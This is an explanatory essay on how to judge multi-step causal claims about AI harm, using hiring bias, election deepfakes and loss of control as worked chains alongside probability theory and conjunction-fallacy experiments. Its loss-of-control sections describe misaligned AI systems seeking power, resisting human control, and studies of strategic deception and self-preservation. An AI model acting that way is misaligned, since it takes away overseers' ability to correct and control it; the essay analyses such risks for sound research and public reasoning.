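# Judging Multi-Step Causal Chains in Claims about AI Harm

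## What a chained claim about AI harm is

A chained claim about AI harm is a claim that an AI system leads to injury or loss through two or more intermediate steps, each of them uncertain. Most serious claims about AI have this form because an AI system by itself produces only text, images, scores or commands to other software. People or machines have to act on that output, and something in the world has to change as a result, before anyone is harmed.

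Researchers who study discrimination, election officials who worry about forged videos and writers who expect a catastrophe from advanced AI all make claims that link a property of a system to an outcome several steps later. Here are three such claims, written out step by step.

In the hiring chain, a biased model costs a group jobs:

1. A model that screens applications scores members of one group lower than equally qualified members of another.
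2. Employers use that model to fill many vacancies.
3. Recruiters follow the scores instead of correcting them.
4. The applicants who lose interviews this way also lose jobs, and do not find equally good ones elsewhere.

In the election chain, AI-made fakes change a result:

1. Someone uses AI to make a convincing fake recording, image or article about a candidate.
2. The fake reaches many voters before they vote.
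3. Some of those voters believe it.
4. Some of the believers switch their vote or stay at home.
5. The candidate loses more votes than the margin, and with them the election.

In the loss-of-control chain, people lose control of their future:

1. Developers build AI systems that can plan, and act on their plans, well enough to gain real power.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers or users did not intend.
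3. Companies or governments deploy them anyway.
4. The deployed systems seek power in ways nobody intended.
5. People fail to stop them, and the loss becomes permanent.

### Links, probabilities and routes

Each numbered step is a link, which takes the chain from one event or state to the next. The links are worth writing out because speakers often skip them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a set of language models (AI systems that process text) to extract the arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The median argument had five premises, and for 76% of the conclusions the speaker had left at least one premise unstated. Speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with about a tenth of their factual ones. Not every premise is a link, since the count includes definitions and value judgements. Still, a listener who hears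 that biased hiring models keep people out of jobs has heard only the start and end of the chain, and must work out the recruiters' part in it himself.

The conditional probability of a link is its probability given that the earlier links have held. For link 3 of the election chain, this is the chance that a voter believes the fake once it has reached her, which may be very different from the chance that a random voter believes it. Suppose the fake circulates mostly among people who already dislike the candidate. They may believe it readily, which makes link 3 look strong, but link 4 is weak because they were never going to vote for him.

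The joint probability is the probability that all the listed links hold. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out a version of the loss-of-control chain in six premises, each after the first conditional on the ones before it. His fifth premise is that unintended power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Its probability is conditional on the first four premises being true and on such systems having already done roughly a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the first premise's probability by the five conditional ones gives the joint probability, which can never exceed the probability of any single link. People often make the mistake of rating a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts, which is called the conjunction fallacy.

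An alternative route is a way to the same harm that skips one or more of the listed links. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes one for the loss-of-control chain. In "passive" loss of control, people undermine their own control by relying on AI for so many important decisions, and no system has to seek power. Someone could also deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, which skips accidental misalignment. The joint probability of one chain is therefore a lower bound on the probability of the harm. Treating it as the whole probability is one way to commit what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages, multiplies their probabilities, and gets a misleadingly low number.

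### Can happen, has happened, is likely, is large

The claim "AI fakes threaten elections" might mean that fakes can change a result, that they have changed one, that they are likely to, or that the damage would be great if they did. People switch between these meanings, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

Showing that every link is possible is enough to show that a harm can happen. Cancer researchers have settled terms for the difference between whether a harm can happen and how likely it is. IARC's *Preamble* (2019), which sets the World Health Organization's cancer agency's rules for classifying substances, defines a hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer and a risk as the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. The agency identifies hazards even where the risk looks low. In 2019 it replaced "risks" with "hazards" in its programme's title.

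Much of the evidence on AI is evidence of hazard in this sense, and readers on both sides mistake it for evidence of risk. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", and they state that this phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. It would therefore be wrong to quote them as finding loss of control either likely or unlikely. Their evidence covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

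A claim that the harm has happened needs an actual case and a reason to attribute it to the AI. American courts face the same problem in cases about toxic substances. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology* that a plaintiff must prove general causation (the exposure can injure someone) and then specific causation (it injured this plaintiff). Studies of groups mostly provide evidence of general causation, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) point out in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*. Similarly, an audit of a hiring model can reveal a gap across thousands of applications without showing that a particular applicant lost a particular job because of the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms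 discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling lets the claims proceed but does not establish that the software caused anyone to lose a job.

Estimating a chain's likelihood requires knowing how often each link holds, out of how many occasions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers two findings on the election chain, both from evidence published before December 2025. In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content, which bears on link 3. Outside experiments, people have used AI for manipulation, but not yet widely, which bears on links 1 and 2. Neither finding covers effects on votes or election results.

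The severity of a harm should be judged separately from its likelihood. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports the two in separate columns. For the risk that AI capabilities cause mass harm, whether through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure, the experts gave a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. They put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% under business as usual. Both figures are judgements rather than counts. Loss of control could be extremely severe, but its likelihood is very uncertain. The hiring chain is nearly the reverse, with a small effect on each applicant and a great many applicants. A gap of two percentage points in interview invitations means 20 fewer invitations per thousand applicants, so the size of the harm depends on how many people apply and how many of those interviews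 would have led to a job.

### Necessary steps, sufficient steps and contributing causes

A step is necessary if the harm cannot occur without it, and sufficient if the harm always follows from it. Most things people call causes are neither. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) describes a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. The experts mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were jointly sufficient for the fire, and that no other sufficient set was present.

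Mackie called this an INUS condition; "contributing cause" is plainer. The hiring chain fits his scheme. Let *E* be the event that a qualified applicant misses an interview because of her group. Then, simplifying,

*E* occurs if and only if (*A* and *B* and not-*C*) or *D*,

where *A* is a biased model, *B* an employer who follows its scores, *C* a reviewer who corrects them, and *D* a prejudiced recruiter working without any model. *A* alone does nothing. Take *A* out of the bracket, though, and the rest of the bracket does nothing either. *D* is an alternative route.

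The loss-of-control literature is fairly careful on this point, more so than many of the people who quote it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that would all have to be present: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. It adds that capability "is not sufficient". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that harm driven by an autonomous system also requires the relevant safeguards to fail to block it, a condition like the missing sprinkler in Mackie's example. Uuk and colleagues declined to combine their eight verdicts into one estimate for loss of control, on the grounds that the literature treats the properties as necessary contributors without showing that together they would be enough. A laboratory demonstration of deception therefore supports only one condition in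 one possible set of conditions for harm.

Whether a link is necessary matters most to someone who wants to refute a chain, because disproving one necessary link is enough. The risk is calling a link necessary too quickly. A proof that AI systems will never seek power would refute Carlsmith's argument, but it would not rule out passive loss of control, which does not require power-seeking.

### What would have happened without the AI

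Blaming a harm on AI implies a claim about what would have happened without the AI. Tort law tests such claims with the but-for test. *Controversial Comment C* (Sanders, 2009) examines the rule that the plaintiff must prove she would not have suffered the harm but for the defendant's conduct. For AI, the comparison is usually with a world in which people did the same job some other way, not one free of prejudice or forgery.

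In the hiring chain, the size and direction of the racial gap depend on which model is tested. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen language models pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in name, 24,024 pairs per model, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, chose applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. All thirteen later models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment on real employers at 108 large American firms, where White names had an advantage of 1.6 points.

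An employer who replaced typical human screening with GPT-3.5-turbo would therefore have widened the gap by about half a point, not by two. With one of the later models, the gap would have closed or reversed. A reversal would also be unequal treatment, but a different harm to different people. The comparison is rough because it sets real callbacks against one-word answers from a model that saw little of each job beyond its title, firm and location. Changing the name on an application shows whether names matter to the model, but showing what the AI changed requires a different counterfactual, a comparison with the recruiter it replaced.

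Audits also do not all agree. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) lists several that found racial and gender gaps in AI screening, including a large experiment in which names associated with Black men received lower scores. It also lists one on Indian interview transcripts that found no significant effect, and cites evidence that ties and the order of the candidates can matter about as much as the demographic differences under study. Whether link 1 of the hiring chain holds therefore depends on the model, prompt and job.

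In the election chain, the finding that AI-written persuasion can match human-written persuasion makes link 3 believable. It also means that a hired writer could have had the same effect on each reader, so whatever AI adds has to come from making fakes more numerous, cheaper, faster to produce or better targeted. Evidence on volume and reach would be more useful here than another persuasion experiment.

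For catastrophic harm, the comparison depends on what the AI does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes harm that an AI system drives by its own decisions, harm that it enables a person to do, and harm that arises from interactions among people, institutions and machines. Removing a system that drives the harm removes that route, but removing one that helps an attacker only matters if the attacker would have failed without it.

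The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the result. If two fakes each lose a candidate more votes than the margin she would otherwise have won by, she would have lost without the first and also without the second, so neither counts as a cause. Legal theorists have an amended version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) traces to ideas like Mackie's. Under this version, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was enough for the result, so both fakes count as causes.

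### Dismissals are chains too

"Safeguards will catch it, and users will notice" is also a causal chain, about as long as the claim of harm it is meant to answer, though it sounds like simple caution. Someone has to build the safeguard and run it where the harm occurs, the safeguard has to detect this particular problem, and a person with authority has to see the alert, believe it and act in time. The part about users can be even weaker. In the hiring chain, a rejected applicant sees one rejection. Even with GPT-3.5-turbo, the two names got different answers in only 5.8% of pairs, and it took thousands of pairs to see which way the differences leaned, so no user was in a position to notice the pattern.

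One real example is an argument by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, which Koçak and colleagues reconstructed from one of the podcast interviews. He argues that AI systems that try to persuade people will face those people's own AI assistants, which will be at least as smart and will block the attempts as a spam filter would. He adds that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and that new advances will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Each step is a forecast, a causal claim or a generalisation from history, and each could be wrong. Across all the interviews, optimistic and pessimistic conclusions rested on similar numbers of premises, averaging 5.47 and 5.85 respectively.

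The same standard must also favour the dismissal where that is due. Alternative routes can lead to safety as well as to harm. If either the safeguards or the users would be enough to prevent the harm, the dismissal is stronger than one that rests on a single chain. LeCun's dismissal, for example, has three parallel routes. A doubter who says only "you have not shown link 3" asserts no chain and has nothing to prove until he claims that link 3 will fail and says why.

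Several kinds of evidence can bear on these chains. Theory and modelling can address every link, including links about systems nobody has built, but the results are only as good as the assumptions. Audits and laboratory tests show what a system does under test conditions, and experiments on people can test single links, such as the effect of exposure on belief. Incident reports can establish that something happened, but seldom how often. Studies of jobs or votes measure the end of the chain, where it is hard to isolate the AI's share. Experts can assess any link, but their judgement is only as reliable as their record. Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. Missing outcome data therefore count for less against the loss-of-control chain than they would against the hiring chain.

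## What probability theory says about a chain of uncertain links

The probability that every link of a chain holds is the product of the links' conditional probabilities. For three links, the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each link added to a chain multiplies the chain's probability by another factor, which is the probability of that link given that all the earlier ones have held. If each of the five links in the election chain has a conditional probability of 0.8, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 0.9 each, it is about 0.59. Someone can therefore rate every step as likely and still have to conclude that the outcome is unlikely, which is easy to miss when agreeing to the steps one at a time. For the whole chain to reach even odds, five equally probable links would each need a conditional probability of about 0.87.

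The chain rule holds for any events, whether or not they are independent. Bad answers come from bad inputs, usually from using P(C), the probability of a link considered on its own, where the rule requires P(C given A and B).

### Links that hold or fail together

If six links are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, their joint probability is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The forecaster Nate Silver used roughly this method to give Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination.

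Now suppose the world might be one of two kinds, equally likely. In one kind every link has a probability of 0.9, and in the other every link has a probability of 0.1. Each link still has a probability of 0.5 on its own, but the joint probability is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27,

about 17 times higher. The chain rule gives the same answer if the conditional probabilities are right. The first link has a probability of 0.5. If it holds, that is good evidence that the world is of the favourable kind, so the second link's probability rises to 0.82. The third link's is 0.89, and the rest are very close to 0.9. The two kinds of world could also represent one forecaster's doubt about which probabilities are correct, a problem for step-by-step estimates of catastrophe.

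In an extreme case, a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue. The probability of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, the rest are too. Treating the draws as independent would give (1/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

Real chains fall somewhere between independent links and the jar. An employer who buys a screening model to cut recruiting staff will probably have nobody free to correct its scores, so links 2 and 3 of the hiring chain tend to hold together. In the loss-of-control chain, weak oversight would make companies more likely to deploy misaligned systems and people less likely to stop them. Correlation can also lower the joint probability. If the fakes that spread furthest are crude jokes that few people believe, wide reach makes belief less likely. Six links at 0.5 each can have a joint probability anywhere from zero,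 if some exclude each other, to 0.5, if they always hold or fail together.

### Several routes to the same harm

Since the joint probability of one path is only a lower bound on the probability of the harm, any alternative routes have to be counted too. For independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ,

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Three independent routes at 5% each give a total probability of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. When the routes are not independent, each p must be the probability that the route produces the harm given that none of the earlier ones has. This is the chain rule again, applied to the harm not happening. If each route has a 5% probability on its own, the total is between 5% and 15% however the three are related.

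Links or routes that share a cause tend to succeed or fail together. This raises the probability that every link in a chain holds, but lowers the probability that at least one of several routes leads to harm. Ignoring correlation can therefore make a forecast too high or too low.

Listing routes can inflate an estimate just as listing stages can deflate one. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance of harm. If the true figure for each is 1%, the chance is 18%. Few people can tell a 1% route from a 5% route by intuition, so an argument that a harm "could happen in so many ways" needs evidence about each one.

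The same formula applies to arguments that dismiss AI harm. Suppose each of the three routes to safety in Yann LeCun's argument has a 30% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 2.7%. But if all three depend on defensive AI being about as capable as offensive AI, losing that parity could disable them all, and the chance that they fail together could be nearly 30%.

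### How much the premises guarantee

People often state their confidence in each premise separately without knowing how the premises depend on one another. The philosopher Ernest Adams found that this is still enough to put a floor under the conclusion. Define the uncertainty *u* of a proposition as the probability that it is false. If an argument is valid, meaning that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, then

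u(conclusion) ≤ u(premise 1) + u(premise 2) + … + u(premise n).

Four premises at 0.95 have uncertainties of 0.05 each, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.80.

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) proves the two-premise case with a matchbox. The box has length 1, and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 must lie lengthwise in it. End to end they would measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. They cannot overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. Treating the pair as a single premise and adding another, then repeating this step, extends the result to any number of premises. The conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true, and may be more probable because it could be true for some other reason.

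The guarantee weakens as the number of premises grows. Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that when every premise is essential, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as large as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. With twenty essential premises at 0.95 each, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is therefore zero. If the premises were independent, it would be at least 0.36.

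A conclusion is safer if it doesn't depend on every premise being true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Nobody should conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, because a single wrong answer could make that false. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it would still be true if up to 29 of those 629 answers were false. Similarly, someone with fifty reports of AI-made fakes in an election can be more confident that at least forty of the reports are accurate than that all fifty are.

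Adams's bound applies only when the premises entail the conclusion, a condition that chained claims often fail to meet. Edgington illustrates this with two cases. Someone who is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if Mary is 90% likely to beat John at tennis and John is 80% likely to beat Sue, nothing follows about whether Mary would beat Sue, because Mary could beat John, John beat Sue, and Sue beat Mary. The claim "Fakes change beliefs, and beliefs change votes" is closer to the tennis case, because the beliefs that fakes change can be different from the beliefs that change votes.

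Adams and Levine also leave out conditional premises, such as "if the fake reaches voters, they will believe it", but note that products of probabilities can replace sums of uncertainties when such premises are used. If the four figures of 0.95 are conditional probabilities of successive links, the chain rule gives a single joint probability, about 0.81. If they are separate judgements about four events, the joint probability can be anything from 0.80 to 0.95.

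### The weakest-link rule

Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defends a version of the principle that an argument is as strong as its weakest link. On his rule, when nothing counts against a conclusion, it is only as justified as the least justified premise or the weakest reason in the argument, whichever is lower. Five links at 0.8 would then support a conclusion at 0.8, whereas the chain rule gives 0.33.

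Pollock argues that multiplying the probabilities of premises would rule out ordinary reasoning. A hundred independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99, have a joint probability of only about 0.37. Yet an engineer building a bridge will use a hundred independent measurements to calculate the size of a girder without hesitation. Pollock concludes that degrees of justification do not behave like probabilities.

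Adams and Levine's survey suggests a different explanation for the girder. If an engineer allows a safety margin, the girder will be thick enough even if several of the hundred measurements are slightly off. Her conclusion is like "at least 600 are Democrats" in the survey, because it doesn't require every measurement to be exactly right. If a single bad measurement would bring down the bridge, the 0.37 probability that all hundred are right would be a reason to measure again.

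The chain rule is the right one for forecasting an event. The joint probability can't exceed the weakest link's probability, and equals it only when the other links are certain to hold whenever the weakest one does. The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link works for iron chains because every link carries the same load, so if the weakest link can hold it, they all can. If each link had a separate chance of snapping, a longer chain would be more likely to break. The weakest-link rule also gives the same score to a chain with one doubtful step and a chain with five equally doubtful ones.

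The weakest-link rule is useful when someone wants Pollock's degree of justification rather than a forecast, for instance to decide which conclusions to accept and reason from. It is also a quick way to reject a claim. If one link has a probability of at most 2%, so does that whole path, and there is no need to estimate the other links.

Pollock also denies that two separate arguments for a conclusion automatically support it better than the stronger one alone. If two people report an assassination, the support depends on how often such a report is true when two people make it. In a community where people confirm each other's stories only when the stories are made up, the second report would make the first less credible. The probabilities of separate routes to a harm still add up, because Pollock's point is about evidence. It does apply to incident reports. For example, two news stories about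 a rigged hiring tool are little better evidence than one if both reporters relied on the same press release.

### Multiplying average effects

The calculations so far multiply probabilities of events. Many studies instead measure average effects, such as how far a message moves opinion. These also shrink along a chain, because each step reaches only some people or works only in part. This is dilution, and a simple version of it is:

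average effect on a population = share reached × average effect on those reached × share of the effect that persists

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for each factor. In an experiment with 5,198 people, some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Support for the policy was about 13 percentage points higher among them than in a group that watched an unrelated video. About a month later, the difference was roughly 5 points. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy was about as persuasive.

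To find out how many people a campaign could get to talk to a chatbot, Chen and colleagues placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 had a conversation in which they made at least two statements, or about 0.9%. The population effect is therefore

0.0088 × 13 points × (5/13) ≈ 0.04 points.

On the same assumptions, an advertisement that reached 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A 13-point effect in the experiment thus translates to about one vote per 2,300 people who see the advertisement.

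Even this may be too high, because Chen and colleagues assume that people recruited by advertisement are as persuadable as paid survey participants, and they count each person won over on the policy as a vote. For their comparison with ordinary campaign videos, they made a pessimistic assumption instead. They asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would survive in a real campaign and used the lowest answer, 1%, although the median was 14%. With the lowest answer, a month of YouTube advertisements reaching 42 million people would gain 21,000 votes. With the median, it would gain about 294,000. If one number in a product could be 14 times larger, so could the product, however precisely the researchers measured the other numbers.

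The chance that an average effect of 0.04 points changes an election depends on the margin, so it should not be read as a 0.04% chance. If the candidate would otherwise have won by two million votes, losing 57,000 would not change the result. If a campaign could concentrate the same effort on a district where the margin was 10,000, it would almost certainly change the result. Dilution gives the number of votes moved, and link 5 of the election chain compares that number with the margin.

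### When two true links do not join

Multiplying average effects also assumes that the links concern the same people. Causal Map (2025), on combining causal claims from interviews, gives an example. A pig farmer reports that compensation for pig diseases gave him more cash, and a wheat farmer reports that having more cash led him to buy more seed. Both may be right, but it does not follow that compensation for pig diseases makes anyone buy seed. Similarly, an audit of one company's hiring model and a study of recruiters who follow the scores of another company's model do not show that recruiters follow the scores of the first.

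The mismatch can even reverse the sign of the overall effect. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment raises an intermediate measure on average, the intermediate measure raises the outcome on average, and yet the treatment lowers the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes testable conditions for ruling it out. Suppose a forged recording has a candidate promising a harsh crackdown. Of every 100 voters, 80 would turn against her if they believed it and 20 would turn to her, but the recording convinces only those 20. The fake increases belief on average, and belief would cost her votes on average, yet the fake gains her 20 votes.

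The first event in a chain may also fail to cause the last, even if each event causes the next. Causation is transitive if, whenever *a* causes *b* and *b* causes *c*, *a* also causes *c*. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, argues that it is not transitive, partly from an example by Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist has to press a button at noon to set off a bomb. Shortly before, a dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and that caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion.

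Hitchcock writes this as equations. Let *D* be 1 if the dog bites and 0 otherwise. Let *P* be 0 if the terrorist does not press the button, 1 if he presses with his right hand and 2 if he presses with his left. Then *P* = 1 + *D*, and the bomb explodes if *P* is 1 or 2. The bite changes *P*, and changing *P* can change whether the bomb explodes. But the bite only moves *P* from 1 to 2, and the bomb explodes either way.

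Claims about AI tools can have this structure. Suppose a propagandist is determined to forge a photograph of a candidate. A company releases an image generator, he uses it instead of his old editing software, and the candidate loses votes because of the forgery. Each link is real, but if the old software would have worked as well, the release did not cause the loss. The philosopher L. A. Paul rejects the dog-bite example, arguing that the bite affected which hand the man used, while the explosion depended only on the button being pressed. Her argument suggests a check that is useful whether or not she is right. The feature of the middle event that the first event explains must be the same feature that brings about the final event.

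This should not become a general excuse for doing what somebody else would have done anyway. Hitchcock also discusses a trainee assassin who shoots his victim while a supervisor stands ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died either way, but the trainee still caused the death. Hitchcock's test holds fixed that the supervisor did not fire, and on that assumption the victim would have lived without the trainee's shot. By the same test, a fake that swings an election is a cause of the result even if a rival forger had another ready.

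Ned Hall's boulder example resembles some dismissals more closely. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder did not save his life. Someone may be making the same mistake if they argue that dangerous models make people safer because they prompt better defences, which prevent attacks. The argument works only if the defences also stop attacks that would have happened without those models.

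### Expected harm

A chain with a joint probability of 2% will probably not end in harm, but that alone does not make it safe to ignore. Edgington describes a disease with one known treatment, which works 40% of the time and has no ill effects. A patient may not believe it will cure her, but she still has good reason to take it.

Expected harm, the standard way to combine likelihood with severity, is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its size. A 2% chance of 10,000 deaths is an expected 200 deaths. A safeguard that halves the probability of one link and leaves the others unchanged halves the joint probability, which saves 100 lives in expectation if the harm has no other route. The safeguard is worth having if it costs less than other ways of saving 100 lives. Its value depends on how much it reduces the probability, so a smaller danger with a cheap remedy can deserve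 attention before a larger one that nobody knows how to reduce.

The same calculation applies to harms that are individually small and nearly certain. If a hiring model reduces a group's interview invitations by 20 per thousand applicants, and one interview in ten leads to a job, the group loses 2,000 jobs per million applicants. Comparing lost jobs with deaths requires a value judgement that cannot be derived from probability theory.

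A serious objection to judging risks by expected harm alone is that a large enough harm can outweigh any improbability, so whoever describes the biggest catastrophe wins the argument. In the extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to harm so many people if you refuse that the expected harm is large however much you doubt the threat. One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but a threshold applied to each risk separately could ignore a million independent one-in-a-million risks, which together have a 63% chance of producing at least one disaster. Also, nobody can tell whether an unprecedented event has a probability of one in a billion or one in a trillion, yet the choice changes the expected harm a thousandfold.

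These difficulties concern probabilities far below those in most of the chains discussed here, so they give little reason to disregard a 1% or 2% chance of catastrophe. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in a given year.

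## Experiments on how people judge chains and detailed scenarios

For most chains about AI, the probabilities in these calculations come from people's judgement. Psychologists have found that people misjudge combined events in several ways. Some of these errors make a chain look too likely, and others make the harm at its end look too unlikely, so adjusting every estimate in the same direction will not correct them.

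### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students committed the conjunction fallacy by choosing the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

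Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. Linda resembles a feminist much more than a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the fit even though it narrows the claim. In a version with eight statements about Linda, one group ranked them by probability and another by how closely she resembled the typical member of each class. The two average rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone avoided the error.

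Training in statistics made little difference on the eight-statement version, where 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error, against 89% of undergraduates who had never studied statistics. On a simpler version, the rate among graduate students with several statistics courses fell to 36%. Knowing the subject did not help much either. Among 103 hospital doctors who ranked patients' likely symptoms, the error rate averaged 91%. For example, when a patient had a blood clot in the lung, doctors tended to rank the combination of shortness of breath and partial paralysis as more likely than partial paralysis, because shortness of breath is typical of the condition. An AI researcher who judges a scenario by how well it fits her picture of AI could make the same error.

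These rates are weak evidence of how often people err in ordinary life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce errors. The rates also vary a lot. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, gave the Linda problem to three groups of psychology students, who rated each statement from 0 to 100. The error rates were 37%, 45% and 67%, and the researchers could not explain the differences. In the second group, only 19% had made the error before reading Linda's description.

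### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

The steps of a chained claim are supposed to cause one another, unlike Linda's job and her feminism. Tversky and Kahneman also tested a scenario with causally linked events. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric means of the estimates, which limit the influence of a few very high answers, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

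Each forecaster saw only one of the two questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. But the group asked about the event that required more to happen gave it more than three times the probability that the other group gave the simpler event. Students showed a similar pattern when they judged the probability of a flood that drowns more than a thousand people. They gave 2.2% for such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

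Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than to ask how likely both are. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion of Poland. People focus on that high conditional probability, P(B given A), and give too little weight to the low probability of the invasion, P(A), which raises their estimate of the probability that both will happen.

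A health survey problem supports this explanation. The researchers asked students whether a man chosen at random from the survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Most (58%) wrongly chose the second answer. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29%. Each fact was as probable as before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

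Adding a motive has the same effect. Students read about a meek businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. Only 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict, but 50% did when the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. A claim that a forged recording will appear the night before a vote and make a candidate lose can gain credibility in the same way. The defeat follows so naturally from the forgery that a reader may forget to ask how often such forgeries appear and how many voters would hear this one.

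The Istanbul result does not show which group was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have been carried away by the story, or the others may have failed to think of an invasion and so put the probability of a suspension too low. A suspension must be at least as probable as an invasion followed by a suspension, but forecasters could satisfy that rule by raising the first estimate or lowering the second. Similarly, a reader whose estimate of catastrophe rises after reading a scenario may have been swayed by a vivid story, or may have learned of a route she had overlooked. She can check by estimating the first step separately. If she thinks an invasion has a probability of 0.2%, learning that it could lead to a suspension should raise her estimate of a suspension by at most 0.2 percentage points.

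### What people mean by "probable"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people who choose the feminist bank teller are reasoning well about a different question. Listeners normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. If "probable" had its mathematical meaning, Linda's description would be useless, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. People therefore take "probable" in an everyday sense, such as "plausible" or "credible", and "feminist bank teller" is a more plausible description of Linda than "bank teller".

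To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the error. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who spoke poor German. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had made the error gave no mathematical paraphrase. In another experiment, some students first judged how typical Linda was of each group, which gave her description a use before the question about probability. Of these students, 59% made the error, compared with 88% of those who went straight to the probability question. Among students who thought aloud, the rates were 27% and 82%.

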